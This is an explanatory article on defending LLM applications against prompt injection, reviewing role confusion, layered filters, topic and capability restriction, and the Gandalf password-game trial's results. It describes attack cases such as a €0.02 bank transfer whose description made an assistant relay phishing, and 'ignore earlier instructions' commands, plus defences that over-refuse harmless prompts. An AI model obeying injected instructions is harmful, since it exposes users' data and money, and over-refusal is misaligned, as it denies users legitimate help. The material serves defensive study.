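# Layered defences, restricted scope and adaptive defences for securing LLM applications

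## Why LLM applications need more than one kind of defence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM application combines such a model with instructions, data sources and sometimes tools for a particular purpose, such as answering customers or sorting email. A prompt attack is text written to make the application depart from its intended behaviour, and anyone who can get text into the model's input can attempt one. Many writers call this "prompt injection", though some keep that term for attacks hidden in documents.

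The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and nobody has solved the problem since. In December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security body OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026). Developers therefore combine several partial defences, restrict what the application may discuss or do, and change the defences as they observe attacks.

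### How an LLM application is put together

A shop might have a customer-service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. Its model receives four kinds of text. The first is the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, which might tell the model to be polite and to refund only damaged or missing goods. The second is the customer's message. The third is text the application retrieves because it is relevant to the message, such as the returns policy. The fourth is the developers' description of the available tools and the format in which the model should request them.

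Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The application joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new message into one sequence of tokens, the small units in which models process text, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The shop's program runs the lookup, adds the result to the sequence and calls the model again. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the application puts the system prompt at the front of every call. This time the model outputs a refund request. The program pays the refund and calls the model a last time to produce the reply to the customer.

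*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) stresses that an LLM can only produce text. The surrounding system holds the credentials and executes the calls, so the model has no direct access to the order database or the money. Each request from the model therefore passes through ordinary program code before it takes effect.

Markers called role tags label each part of an LLM's input as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these labels different degrees of authority. But the labels are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the text, so they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into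 a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. David C writes that current LLMs enforce no equivalent boundary because a model only ever predicts the next token from all the text so far.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) show that role tags can have little influence on which role a model assigns to text. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied the probes to text whose style suggested one role and whose tag declared another, the model's internal activity matched the role suggested by the style. The degree of this confusion also predicted which attacks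 would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Several groups are trying to supply the missing boundary. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on conflicting instructions so that it ranks system messages above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and all of these above text from tools. On one benchmark of users attacking a developer's instructions, the model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. On conflicts between system and developer messages it stayed at 0.86, and a general preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. *ASIDE* (2025) works inside the model, giving each token one of two numerical representations depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*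 (2026) uses special tags and trains models to treat input as material to read, even when it is worded as a command. These methods can make attacks harder, but a reliable label does not guarantee reliable behaviour. The model has to learn to act on the label, and an attacker can search for cases where that learned behaviour fails.

### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct prompt attack, the user is the attacker. For example, a customer of the shop might invent a hardship or pose as a manager to get a refund for a kettle that arrived undamaged.

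In an indirect attack, the attacker doesn't need to talk to the assistant and can instead place instructions in something the application will read later, such as a product review or an email to the support desk. When a customer asks about the product, the application retrieves the review, and the model may follow the instructions as though the shop or the customer had written them. The resulting request carries the customer's permissions, so it might expose the customer's address. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a component that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that LLMs are "inherently confusable".

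Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Whoever sends a bank transfer also writes its description, and the assistant read those descriptions when a customer asked about recent transactions. A transfer of €0.02 was enough to make the assistant pass on a phishing message. This is a vendor's account of its own test, and no customer lost money in it, but the conditions that made the attack possible are common, and the shop's assistant also reads text written by strangers.

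### Where a defence can sit

A developer can place a defence before the model, inside it, after it, or around its tools.

A filter inspects incoming text before it reaches the model. It may be a list of forbidden phrases, a guard classifier (a separate trained model that labels text as allowed or not allowed) or an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to make the same decision). Phrase lists are the weakest, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack. Better classifiers struggle for a different reason. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists play on people. One attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, was a plausible office email that worked half of the time in testing. To catch such an attack, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose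 it. For example, when a customer tells the shop that a refund never arrived, the filter cannot tell from the message alone whether this is true.

Defences inside the model include the wording of the system prompt and the training described above. They act on every request, but developers cannot easily tell when they have stopped an attack, because the model's response may look like any other answer.

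An output check examines the model's reply or requested action before it takes effect. Unlike an input filter, it can compare the input with the output. If the reply contains another customer's address, the check can catch it even if the input looked harmless. However, an LLM judge used for this check can also be manipulated, because it has to read text that the attacker may have influenced.

The developer can put deterministic controls around the tools, which are limits that ordinary program code enforces without relying on a model's judgement. The shop's program might reject any refund larger than the price paid, or any refund on an order that belongs to somebody else, without needing to recognise an attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends such controls wherever a developer can express the desired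 security property outside the model. Many properties are hard to express that way. For example, the program cannot tell whether the kettle is broken, so a customer who lies about it can still get a refund within the limits, as they might from a human clerk.

Each position leaves something uncovered, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that no single defence is enough. They propose using deterministic controls to limit what the application can do, and filters and model training to reduce the remaining risk.

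### Layering, restriction and adaptation

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) describes three strategies for defending LLM applications and reports a trial of them with players of an online password game. Developers can layer several defences, restrict the application's scope so that there is less to defend, or adapt the defences based on what has been observed.

Layering, which has the older name defence in depth, means using several defences together so that a later one may stop an attack that an earlier one missed, or limit the damage. Each defence is a layer, so the shop has three if it runs a guard classifier on incoming messages, checks replies and caps refunds. The simplest rule for combining filters is to block a message when any one of them objects. Adding a filter under this rule never lets more attacks through, but it may block more honest customers. The extra filter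 helps less when it misses the same attacks as the others.

Restriction comes in two forms. Topic restriction limits the subjects the application will discuss and the tasks it will take on, so that the shop's assistant declines to write poems or discuss politics. Capability restriction limits the data the application can read and the actions it can take. Developers might let the assistant read only the logged-in customer's orders, or give it no refund tool at all. The two forms protect against different things. A topic limit does not exclude a fraudulent refund request, because refunds are on topic. An assistant with no tools cannot pay anyone, but it can still embarrass the shop if it will chat about anything. Topic limits usually depend on a model's judgement of what counts as on topic (Pfister and colleagues set theirs through the system prompt), while program code can enforce capability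 limits.

An adaptive defence changes its behaviour in response to attacks already observed, within a session or over time. The version Pfister and colleagues studied counts the messages a filter has blocked in a session and ends the session once the count reaches a threshold. A low threshold stops attackers sooner but locks out more honest customers who accidentally trip the filter. Over months, the shop's developers could also retrain a guard classifier on attacks found in their logs.

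An adaptive attacker, as distinct from an adaptive defence, revises attacks using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it, including refusals. Either can occur without the other, since an attacker can adapt to a filter that never changes and a defence can adapt even when each attacker tries only once. Researchers use "adaptive attack" to refer only to the attacker's behaviour. In practice, an attacker's revisions can also help defenders. David C advises logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and the early failures can reveal the attempt.

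The three strategies overlap. A cap on refunds is a layer in the stack and a capability restriction at once.

### Where defence in depth comes from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies began to back their front lines with deep systems of connected trenches and strong points. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military term "lines of defense" for safeguards such as sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The exact phrase appeared at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency later codified the practice. Its *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) lists five levels, from conservative design to emergency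 response outside the plant, which aim first to prevent accidents and second to limit their consequences. It treats the independence of the levels as a key element. In computing, the US National Security Agency promoted the same idea as layers of controls throughout an IT system. The best-known picture of the idea comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through only where the holes in every slice line up.

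Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, apply the engineering tradition to LLM applications. They suggest placing several dissimilar filters on inputs and outputs, and designing the system to fall back to a safe state, such as handing over to a person, when something looks abnormal. The analogy is weakened by the fact that attackers search for places where the holes in the defences line up, whereas in a reactor this happens by accident. Partly for this reason, Gutfraind and Bier consider it impractical to list every possible failure of an LLM system and estimate its probability, which is the standard engineering method.

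### Attack success and false refusal

Judging any of these strategies takes at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or attack goals, that succeed in a given test. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks. Suppose the shop's testers send 200 attacks and 12 of them obtain an improper refund. The attack success rate is 12/200, or 6%. They also send 1,000 genuine customer messages and the defence blocks 30, so the false refusal rate is 3%.

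Genuine customers vastly outnumber attackers, so the defence turns away many customers even though it blocks only a small percentage of them. If the assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and 20 of them are attacks, the defence stops about 19 attacks and turns away about 300 customers.

The first number can also mislead because it is calculated per attempt rather than per attacker. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better still. Pfister and colleagues therefore look at whole sessions and measure the share of attackers who never succeed.

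Blocking every message would stop every attack but make the assistant useless, so a developer has to balance security against usefulness. Pfister and colleagues score a defence as V = (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q measures security, R measures usefulness to legitimate users, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer puts on usefulness. For single messages, Q can be the share of attacks that fail and R the share of genuine requests that go through. The shop's defence then has Q = 0.94 and R = 0.97. A stricter one might let through only 1% of attacks but block 15% of genuine requests, giving Q = 0.99 and R = 0.85. With λ = 0.5, the shop's defence scores higher, 0.955 to 0.920. With λ = 0.2, which might suit an assistant that can pay out large sums, the stricter one scores higher, 0.962 to 0.946.

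Neither rate measures every way a defence can make an application less useful. A system prompt full of warnings can make the assistant's answers shorter or less helpful without blocking anything, so the number of refusals won't change.

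## The Gandalf trial of all three strategies

Pfister and colleagues measured security and both drawbacks of defences, refusals and poorer answers, through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. They released the study in January 2025 and published it in that year's proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Lakera, the company behind the study, sells Lakera Guard, software that detects and blocks prompt attacks, and advertises it on its web page about the work of Pfister and colleagues. In September 2025 the security company Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera, and listed the Gandalf attack data among the strengths of Lakera's platform (Check Point, 2025). The purchase cost about $190 million in net cash (Check Point, 2026). Lakera therefore had a commercial reason to find that developers need more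 than the model's own defences. However, the trial did not test Lakera's product, and the company released the attacks and the analysis code, so other researchers can check the calculations.

### Sessions and scores

Pfister and colleagues call their framework the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model, or D-SEC. In this framework, a developer builds and defends an application that two separate groups use, attackers and legitimate users. Both groups interact with it in sessions, each a series of prompts and responses, and can use each response to decide what to send next. The framework can therefore describe attackers who learn from refusals and defences that take earlier messages into account.

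Two values summarise a session. N is the number of prompts the person sent, and B is 1 if the defence blocked the session and 0 if it did not. An attacker's session counts as blocked only if every attack in it failed, while a user's session counts as blocked if the defence refused even one message. Pfister and colleagues define three measures from these values:

- The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the probability that B = 1 in an attacker's session.
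- The session completion rate (SCR) is the probability that B = 0 in a legitimate user's session.
- Attacks per exploit (APE) is the average of N over the attackers who succeeded.

Suppose 100 people try to cheat the shop's assistant, and 80 give up without getting an improper refund. The attacker failure rate is then 0.80. If the other 20 sent 300 messages between them, the number of attacks per exploit is 15. If 950 of 1,000 honest customers finish their business without a refusal, the session completion rate is 0.95. Developer utility is the weighted score introduced earlier, V = (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q in the trial is the attacker failure rate and R is the session completion rate.

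The attacker failure rate depends on players' patience as well as on the defence. A session in the game ends when the player enters the right password or stops playing, so a player who gets bored counts as a defeated attacker. On the first level, where the model has no instruction to keep the password secret, between 10% and 17% of sessions still ended in failure. Someone who stood to gain money might persist longer than a player. The attacks per exploit metric leaves out everyone who gave up, so it probably understates the effort a typical attacker would need. D-SEC also gives every successful attack the same weight, although Pfister and colleagues note that a developer could weight attacks by severity.

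### The levels and the randomization

Gandalf has been online since May 2023. For the trial, which ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024, Pfister and colleagues built a version with six levels:

- Level A gives the model the password and has no defence.
- Level B adds a weak defence to the system prompt, consisting of a short instruction or a few examples of correct behaviour.
- Level C1 adds a substring check to B. This is ordinary program code that blocks a message or reply on the basis of particular words in it.
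- Level C2 adds an LLM judge to B. The judge reads the player's message and the model's reply and decides whether to block the reply.
- Level C3 replaces the weak prompt with a long one that describes in detail what the model may and may not do.
- Level D combines the substring check, the judge and the long prompt.

The levels came in three setups, which differed in how narrow the application was. The general setup was an open-ended assistant. In the topic setup, from level B onwards, the model was supposed to discuss only wizards. In the summarization setup, the model had to summarize the player's text in one sentence. This setup simulates indirect attacks, since the model receives the player's text as a document to process. Some defences also changed with the setup. For example, the substring check refused any message containing "password" or "secret" in the general setup, but refused any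 message without "wizard" in the topic setup.

The game randomly assigned each player a setup, an order for the three C levels and one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4). Differences between setups at the start of the game therefore cannot be due to better players choosing an easier setup. Everyone started with A and B, and only those who passed all three C levels could reach D. Comparisons at later levels are less protected from differences in skill, because the earlier defences have already stopped some players.

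On 23 October, during the trial, Pfister and colleagues also changed the assignment probabilities to send more players to the setups and models for which they had too little data. As a result, a larger share of Summarization's players came in the later weeks, when GPT-3.5 was less common. Figures that pool the three models mix them in different proportions for different setups, so comparisons within a single model are safer.

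The trial collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players in about 36,200 sessions, where one session is one player's attempt at one level. The players also entered 59,535 password guesses. The game is especially useful as a source of data because a correct guess shows that an attack worked, so nobody has to judge what the attacker intended or whether a reply was harmful.

Lakera's *Gandalf* collection on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, has a file of about 339,000 rows containing the prompts and guesses. Separate files hold the reruns used to study layering and adaptation, and the responses to harmless prompts. The licence forbids using the data to attack a system without its owner's consent.

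Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so Pfister and colleagues needed another source of legitimate messages. Their BasicUser set contains 1,000 prompts drawn at random from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their BorderlineUser set contains 60 harmless prompts that they wrote and expected the defences to mistake for attacks, such as questions about password security or requests to spell a word. They sent both sets to every combination of level and model, but only in the general setup.

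### Restricting the application

Players solved fewer levels on average in the two narrower setups with all three models. With GPT-4o-mini, they averaged 1.50 levels in the general setup, 1.12 in the topic setup and 1.01 in summarization. With GPT-4, the averages were 1.73, 1.37 and 1.28. With GPT-3.5, the oldest model, the topic restriction lowered the average only slightly, from 1.95 to 1.81, but summarization lowered it to 1.27.

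These averages mostly reflect what happened early in the game, because most players never got past the C levels. The attacker failure rates for each level give a more detailed picture:

| Setup | Model | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| General | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| General | GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
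| Topic | GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Topic | GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Topic | GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Summarization | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Summarization | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Summarization | GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

At level B, where the only defence is a weak prompt, attackers failed more often in both restricted setups than in the general setup with all three models. With GPT-4, their failure rate rose from 0.20 in the general setup to 0.52 in the topic setup and 0.53 in summarization. Restricting the setup also helped at C2, but the results were uneven at the other levels. With every model, attackers failed less often in the topic setup at C3, and in summarization at D, than in the general setup at the same level.

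Part of the explanation is that different people reached the later levels. In the general setup 62.4% of players passed level B, compared with 38.4% in the topic setup and 25.6% in summarization. Players who passed a harder level B were probably more skilled or more determined, and so more likely to beat the next defence. A lower failure rate at C3 therefore doesn't show that the restriction made the application weaker. Differences between versions of the same level also matter. A check that only requires the word "wizard" is easy to satisfy, and with two of the three models C1 was no stronger in the topic setup than in the general one.

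Counting every player assigned to a setup is one way to avoid the selection problem. In the general setup, 24.4% of players passed all the C levels, compared with 15.7% in the topic setup and 6.3% in summarization. The shares who also beat level D were 0.7%, 1.0% and 0.4% respectively, so by the end of the game the topic restriction had no visible advantage over the general assistant. Because these last shares represent very few people (somewhere between 60 and 150 across the whole trial) and the mix of models differed between the setups, I would not read much into the difference between 0.7% and 1.0%. The evidence that a narrow application is harder to attack is good when the other defences are weak, but inconclusive when they are strong.

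Restriction also changed which attacks worked. Pfister and colleagues trained classifiers to sort the attacks by technique and estimated how often each technique succeeded, adjusting for the level and the model. Commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded about half the time in summarization but only about a fifth of the time in the general setup. This makes sense because the summarizing model is supposed to treat the player's text as material to summarize, so the attacker first has to make the model treat it as a command. Disguised or encoded text succeeded much less often in the topic setup than in the general one, probably because the model did not recognise it as about wizards.

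The trial doesn't show how much restriction hindered legitimate users, because the harmless prompts went only to the general setup. Pfister and colleagues advise developers to check this themselves. The trial also didn't test capability restriction. The model had no tools in any setup and always had the password in its input, whereas a developer who was free to choose would leave the password out.

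### Combining the defences

Level D was the hardest to reach, and Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9% of the players who played it beat it in the general setup, 6.3% in summarization and 6.4% in the topic setup. These percentages appear to conflict with the failure rates in the table above. In summarization, failure rates of 0.58, 0.83 and 0.75 mean that 17% to 42% of sessions succeeded, depending on the model, so no average of the success rates could be 6.3%.

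The two sets of figures seem to have different denominators. In the summarization setup, 6.3% of all players passed the C levels and 0.4% beat D, and 0.4 divided by 6.3 is about 6.3%. The same division gives the reported percentages in the other two setups. The low figures therefore appear to be shares of everyone who qualified for level D, including people who never tried it, while the failure rates cover only actual sessions. If so, between about 15% and 37% of the qualified players in summarization attempted D. The failure rates are then the better measure of how well D resisted people who tried to beat it. In the general setup, about one session in five succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

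Even the failure rates do not measure how much combining the defences adds to using them separately. Level D adds two further defences to the long prompt of C3, which should not make the password easier to extract, yet attackers failed less often at D than at C3 in six of the nine combinations of setup and model. The likely reason is that only the most successful players reached D, after beating C3 and each of the other defences separately. The attacks per exploit suggest that these players had to work hard. In the general setup, those who beat D needed an average of 42 prompts against GPT-3.5 and 87 against GPT-4, compared with 28 and 34 at C3. But the samples are tiny, and for summarization with GPT-4o-mini the average at D was just 2.

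Pfister and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, sending the same attacks to all the defences. They took the last prompt from every session on the C levels, in the general and topic setups, and removed duplicates. The last prompt either revealed the password or, in a failed session, was probably the player's best effort. They resent each prompt to level B and all three C levels, keeping the original model and setup. They then discarded the attacks that level B blocked, so that easily blocked attacks would not inflate the results.

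Only 14.5% of the remaining attacks were blocked by all three defences, while 87% were blocked by at least one, so when one defence missed an attack, another usually blocked it. This is better evidence for layering than the results at level D, because each defence faced the same attacks.

A developer then has to decide how many of the three defences must flag a message before the application blocks it. An "or" rule blocks a message if any defence flags it, and an "and" rule blocks it only if all three do. Pfister and colleagues used the 60 borderline prompts to represent legitimate users and found that the "or" rule had a security of 0.87 and a usefulness of 0.62, compared with 0.15 and 0.99 for the "and" rule. If the developer gives security and usefulness equal weight (λ = 0.5), the "or" rule scores 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.62, or about 0.75, and the "and" rule scores 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.99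 = 0.57.

The table below gives the scores for other weights and the best score Pfister and colleagues found by trying every possible rule. The last two columns, included for comparison, follow from the definition of V, since blocking everything has a security of 1 and a usefulness of 0, and blocking nothing has the reverse.

| λ (weight on usefulness) | "Or" rule | "And" rule | Best rule | Block everything | Block nothing |
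|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The "or" rule beats the "and" rule until λ reaches about 0.66. Once λ passes about 0.70, the "or" rule scores lower than having no defence, because it refuses so many of the borderline prompts. If λ is below about 0.17, an application that blocks everything scores highest. A developer using this score would therefore also need to set a minimum level of usefulness.

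### Finding the best rule

Each message has a pattern s of three digits, one for each defence, with 1 if the defence flags the message and 0 if it does not. For example, (1, 0, 0) means that only the substring check flagged the message. The share of attacks with pattern s is p_A(s), and the share of legitimate messages with that pattern is p_U(s). A combined rule f assigns 1 to the patterns it blocks and 0 to those it allows.

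Security is the share of attacks that the rule blocks, which is the sum of f(s) · p_A(s) over all eight patterns. Usefulness is the share of legitimate messages that the rule allows, which is the sum of (1 − f(s)) · p_U(s). Developer utility is therefore

V = Σ [(1 − λ) · f(s) · p_A(s) + λ · (1 − f(s)) · p_U(s)].

The study's appendix appears to print this formula with the two conditions swapped, so that it rewards a rule for allowing attacks and blocking users. The mistake seems to be only in the text, since the published scores agree with the formula above. For example, with λ = 0, the published score for blocking everything is 1, but the printed formula would give 0.

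Each pattern contributes its own term to the sum, so the developer can decide about each one separately. Blocking the pattern s adds (1 − λ) · p_A(s) to the score, and allowing it adds λ · p_U(s). The best rule blocks s whenever the first quantity is larger, which is the same as saying

p_A(s) / p_U(s) > λ / (1 − λ).

The ratio on the left measures how much more common the pattern is among attacks than among legitimate messages. In the trial, 13% of attacks and 62% of borderline prompts drew no objection, so the ratio for (0, 0, 0) is about 0.2. For (1, 1, 1), with 15% of attacks and 1% of borderline prompts, it is about 15. If λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the rule should allow the first pattern and block the second. The intermediate patterns depend on which defence objected. At λ = 0.75, the rule that Pfister and colleagues print allows a message when only the substring check objects.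 (Their list of allowed patterns repeats one entry, so the complete rule is unclear.)

Three defences produce eight patterns and therefore 256 possible rules. Pfister and colleagues chose among these rules using only 60 borderline prompts, each sent to three models. They report no separate test on new prompts, so the optimized rule may look better than it is. Its advantage at λ = 0.5, 0.79 against 0.75, is small enough that some of it could be luck.

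The security figure of 0.87 could be too high or too low. The players wrote these attacks against one defence at a time, and most of them had not tried to get past all three together, so the figure may overstate how well the combination would resist someone who did. It could also be too low, because the experiment counted an attack as undetected whenever the application didn't refuse, even if the reply gave nothing away. When Pfister and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o, more attacks went unblocked, but many of the replies withheld the password in wording that was missing from the experiment's list of refusal phrases.

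### False refusals and shorter answers

Whether the combination is worthwhile also depends on who the legitimate users are. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each level refused, excluding those the undefended model also refused.

| Level | Ordinary, GPT-3.5 | Ordinary, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary, GPT-4 | Borderline, GPT-3.5 | Borderline, GPT-4o-mini | Borderline, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
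| B | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| C1 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 23.7 | 26.3 |
| C2 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| C3 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| D | 11.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 42.0 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

With the two newer models, the combined defence refused about 2% of ordinary prompts. It refused about a third of borderline prompts with GPT-4o-mini and about a quarter with GPT-4. Pfister and colleagues attribute the extra refusals of ordinary prompts at C1 and D to the substring check, which cannot distinguish a question about choosing a good password from an attempt to steal one. The percentages for borderline prompts are rough because there were so few of them, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 at level D runs from about 16% to 40%.

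The scores for combining the defences used only the borderline prompts, which Pfister and colleagues wrote to trigger the defences. If users had sent ordinary prompts instead, the usefulness of the "or" rule would be roughly 0.95 rather than 0.62, because level D refused about 5% of these prompts on average across the three models. This treats level D as equivalent to the "or" rule, which is only approximately true. With λ = 0.75, the rule's score would rise from 0.68 to about 0.93, and it would beat having no defence until λ reached about 0.95. A shop whose customers ask about kettles could therefore reasonably use a combination that would refuse too many legitimate questions on an IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords.

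To measure the loss of usefulness that refusals don't capture, Pfister and colleagues compared answers from levels B and C3, where the system prompt is the only defence, with answers from the undefended level A. With GPT-4 and the long defensive prompt, the median answer was about 85% as long as the undefended one, although this level refused only 0.2% of ordinary prompts. With the short prompt, it was about 98% as long. GPT-4o's answers were shortened somewhat less by the long prompt, to about 89%.

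The content changed as well. Pfister and colleagues compared answers by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. For GPT-4, the median similarity to the undefended answer was 0.96 with the short prompt and 0.93 with the long one. Two answers from the same undefended model would probably differ a little too, so the fall from 0.96 to 0.93 is more informative than the distance of either number from 1. Nobody rated the answers for quality, and a shorter answer can be better, but the results do show that a defensive prompt affects users even when their requests are never refused.

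### Ending a session after repeated flags

Pfister and colleagues' adaptive defence ends a session after T flagged messages. They tested it on sessions in which the player found the password with a final prompt that none of the three C defences blocked. They reran every prompt in those sessions, including the earlier failed attempts, and counted the flags.

The combined defence with T = 3 would have ended the session before the successful prompt in 75% of these cases. It can act on the attempts that led up to a successful attack, so it does not need to detect the successful attack itself. In the general setup, for example, players who beat the substring check at C1 needed between 16 and 22 prompts on average, which gave the defences many chances to flag an earlier attempt.

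The 75% comes from replaying old sessions in which players could fail as often as they liked without penalty, so they had no reason to be careful. Someone who knew that the third flag would end the session might test attacks elsewhere first, send fewer suspicious messages, or open a new session after each ban. The result shows that a threshold would catch people who behave as these players did, but it probably overestimates how well the threshold would work against people who know the rule.

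The estimate of how much this harms legitimate users is also indirect. Both sets of harmless prompts consist of single messages, so Pfister and colleagues had no real user sessions to replay. They assumed that legitimate users' sessions were as long as the attackers', and calculated how often a session would reach the threshold if each message had the same independent chance of being falsely flagged. Real users are likely to differ in both respects. They may ask one or two questions and leave, in which case the estimate is too pessimistic. But someone whose job involves passwords may be flagged repeatedly, and the assumption of independence understates how often that person would reach the threshold.

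The best threshold again depends on λ, and was 2 for the combined defence with borderline prompts and λ = 0.4. On its web page about the study, the company recommends the approach in more general terms and gives the example of blocking people after four suspicious prompts.

### What the trial held fixed

Pfister and colleagues warn against using the results to rank system prompts, LLM judges and substring checks, because they put more work into some defences than others. The judge at C2 was unexpectedly weak. With GPT-3.5 in the general setup, attackers failed in only 15% of sessions at C2, compared with 21% at level B, even though C2 added the judge to level B's defence. Selection probably explains part of this, since everyone at C2 had already passed B. Pfister and colleagues also suggest that the judge was prone to the same attacks as the model it guarded, because the two were always the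 same model. A judge built on a different model might have caught more of them. The trial did not include a trained guard classifier, a kind of filter that many companies now sell, so it provides no direct evidence about how well those work.

Until 21 October, the long prompt in the general setup mistakenly contained a wrong password next to the right one. Pfister and colleagues did not investigate the effect but believe it was small. Their description of level D in the topic setup lists the substring check and the long prompt but not the judge, which may be a misprint.

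All three models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. The rerun with GPT-4o shows that the side effects of a defence can change quickly from one model to the next. With the long defensive prompt, GPT-4o refused none of the borderline prompts, while GPT-4 had refused 3.5% and GPT-4o-mini 11.9%. But the rerun used attacks that players had written against other models, so it doesn't show how well people would do if they adapted their attacks to GPT-4o.

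The most serious limit on the trial is that the attackers had only one goal. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies prompt attacks, points out that all nine of Gandalf's attack categories are ways of getting a model to reveal a fixed password. Because the password is a known string, code can search for it in every reply. The shop has no such string to search for when a customer lies about a broken kettle. A substring check's usefulness as one layer, and the share of attacks that only it catches, could be quite different in an application where the attacker's goal isn't to extract a particular word. Pfister and colleagues accept that the narrow task limits what they can conclude about other applications.

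Lakera later ran a broader version of the game with the UK AI Security Institute. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes ten simulated applications in which the attacker's goals include stealing data, planting content and misusing tools. The game collected 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues used 210 of the strongest to test 34 models, each under three defences: a basic system prompt, a more detailed prompt, and the basic prompt plus an LLM judge. The most secure model overall was also the most secure under each of the three defences, and most models did better when they reasoned before answering.

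This answers the complaint about the single password but leaves other gaps in the evidence. Bazinska and colleagues set out to compare models, so they did not add external filters or measure how much the defences hindered legitimate users. The judge was again the same model as the one it protected. They also tested single steps in an application's work, so the results cannot show whether ending a session after repeated flags would help.

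## What attackers who adapt do to measured security

Pfister and colleagues found that three defences together blocked 87% of attacks. They tested the combination by replaying prompts that players had earlier written against one defence at a time. This is a static evaluation, in which the tester runs a fixed list of attacks and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker changes the attacks in response to the defence.

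A static evaluation only measures how well a defence handles attacks that already exist. Suppose the shop's developers collect 500 published attacks and their guard classifier blocks 499 of them. The attack success rate is 0.2%, whether the classifier has learned to recognise manipulation in general or only the wording of published attacks. But a real attacker who gets a refusal can keep rewording the message, and will probably get past the classifier much more easily if it has only learned the wording.

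### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As in the earlier shop example, if each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. A defence that lowers p to 0.1% reduces the chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%.

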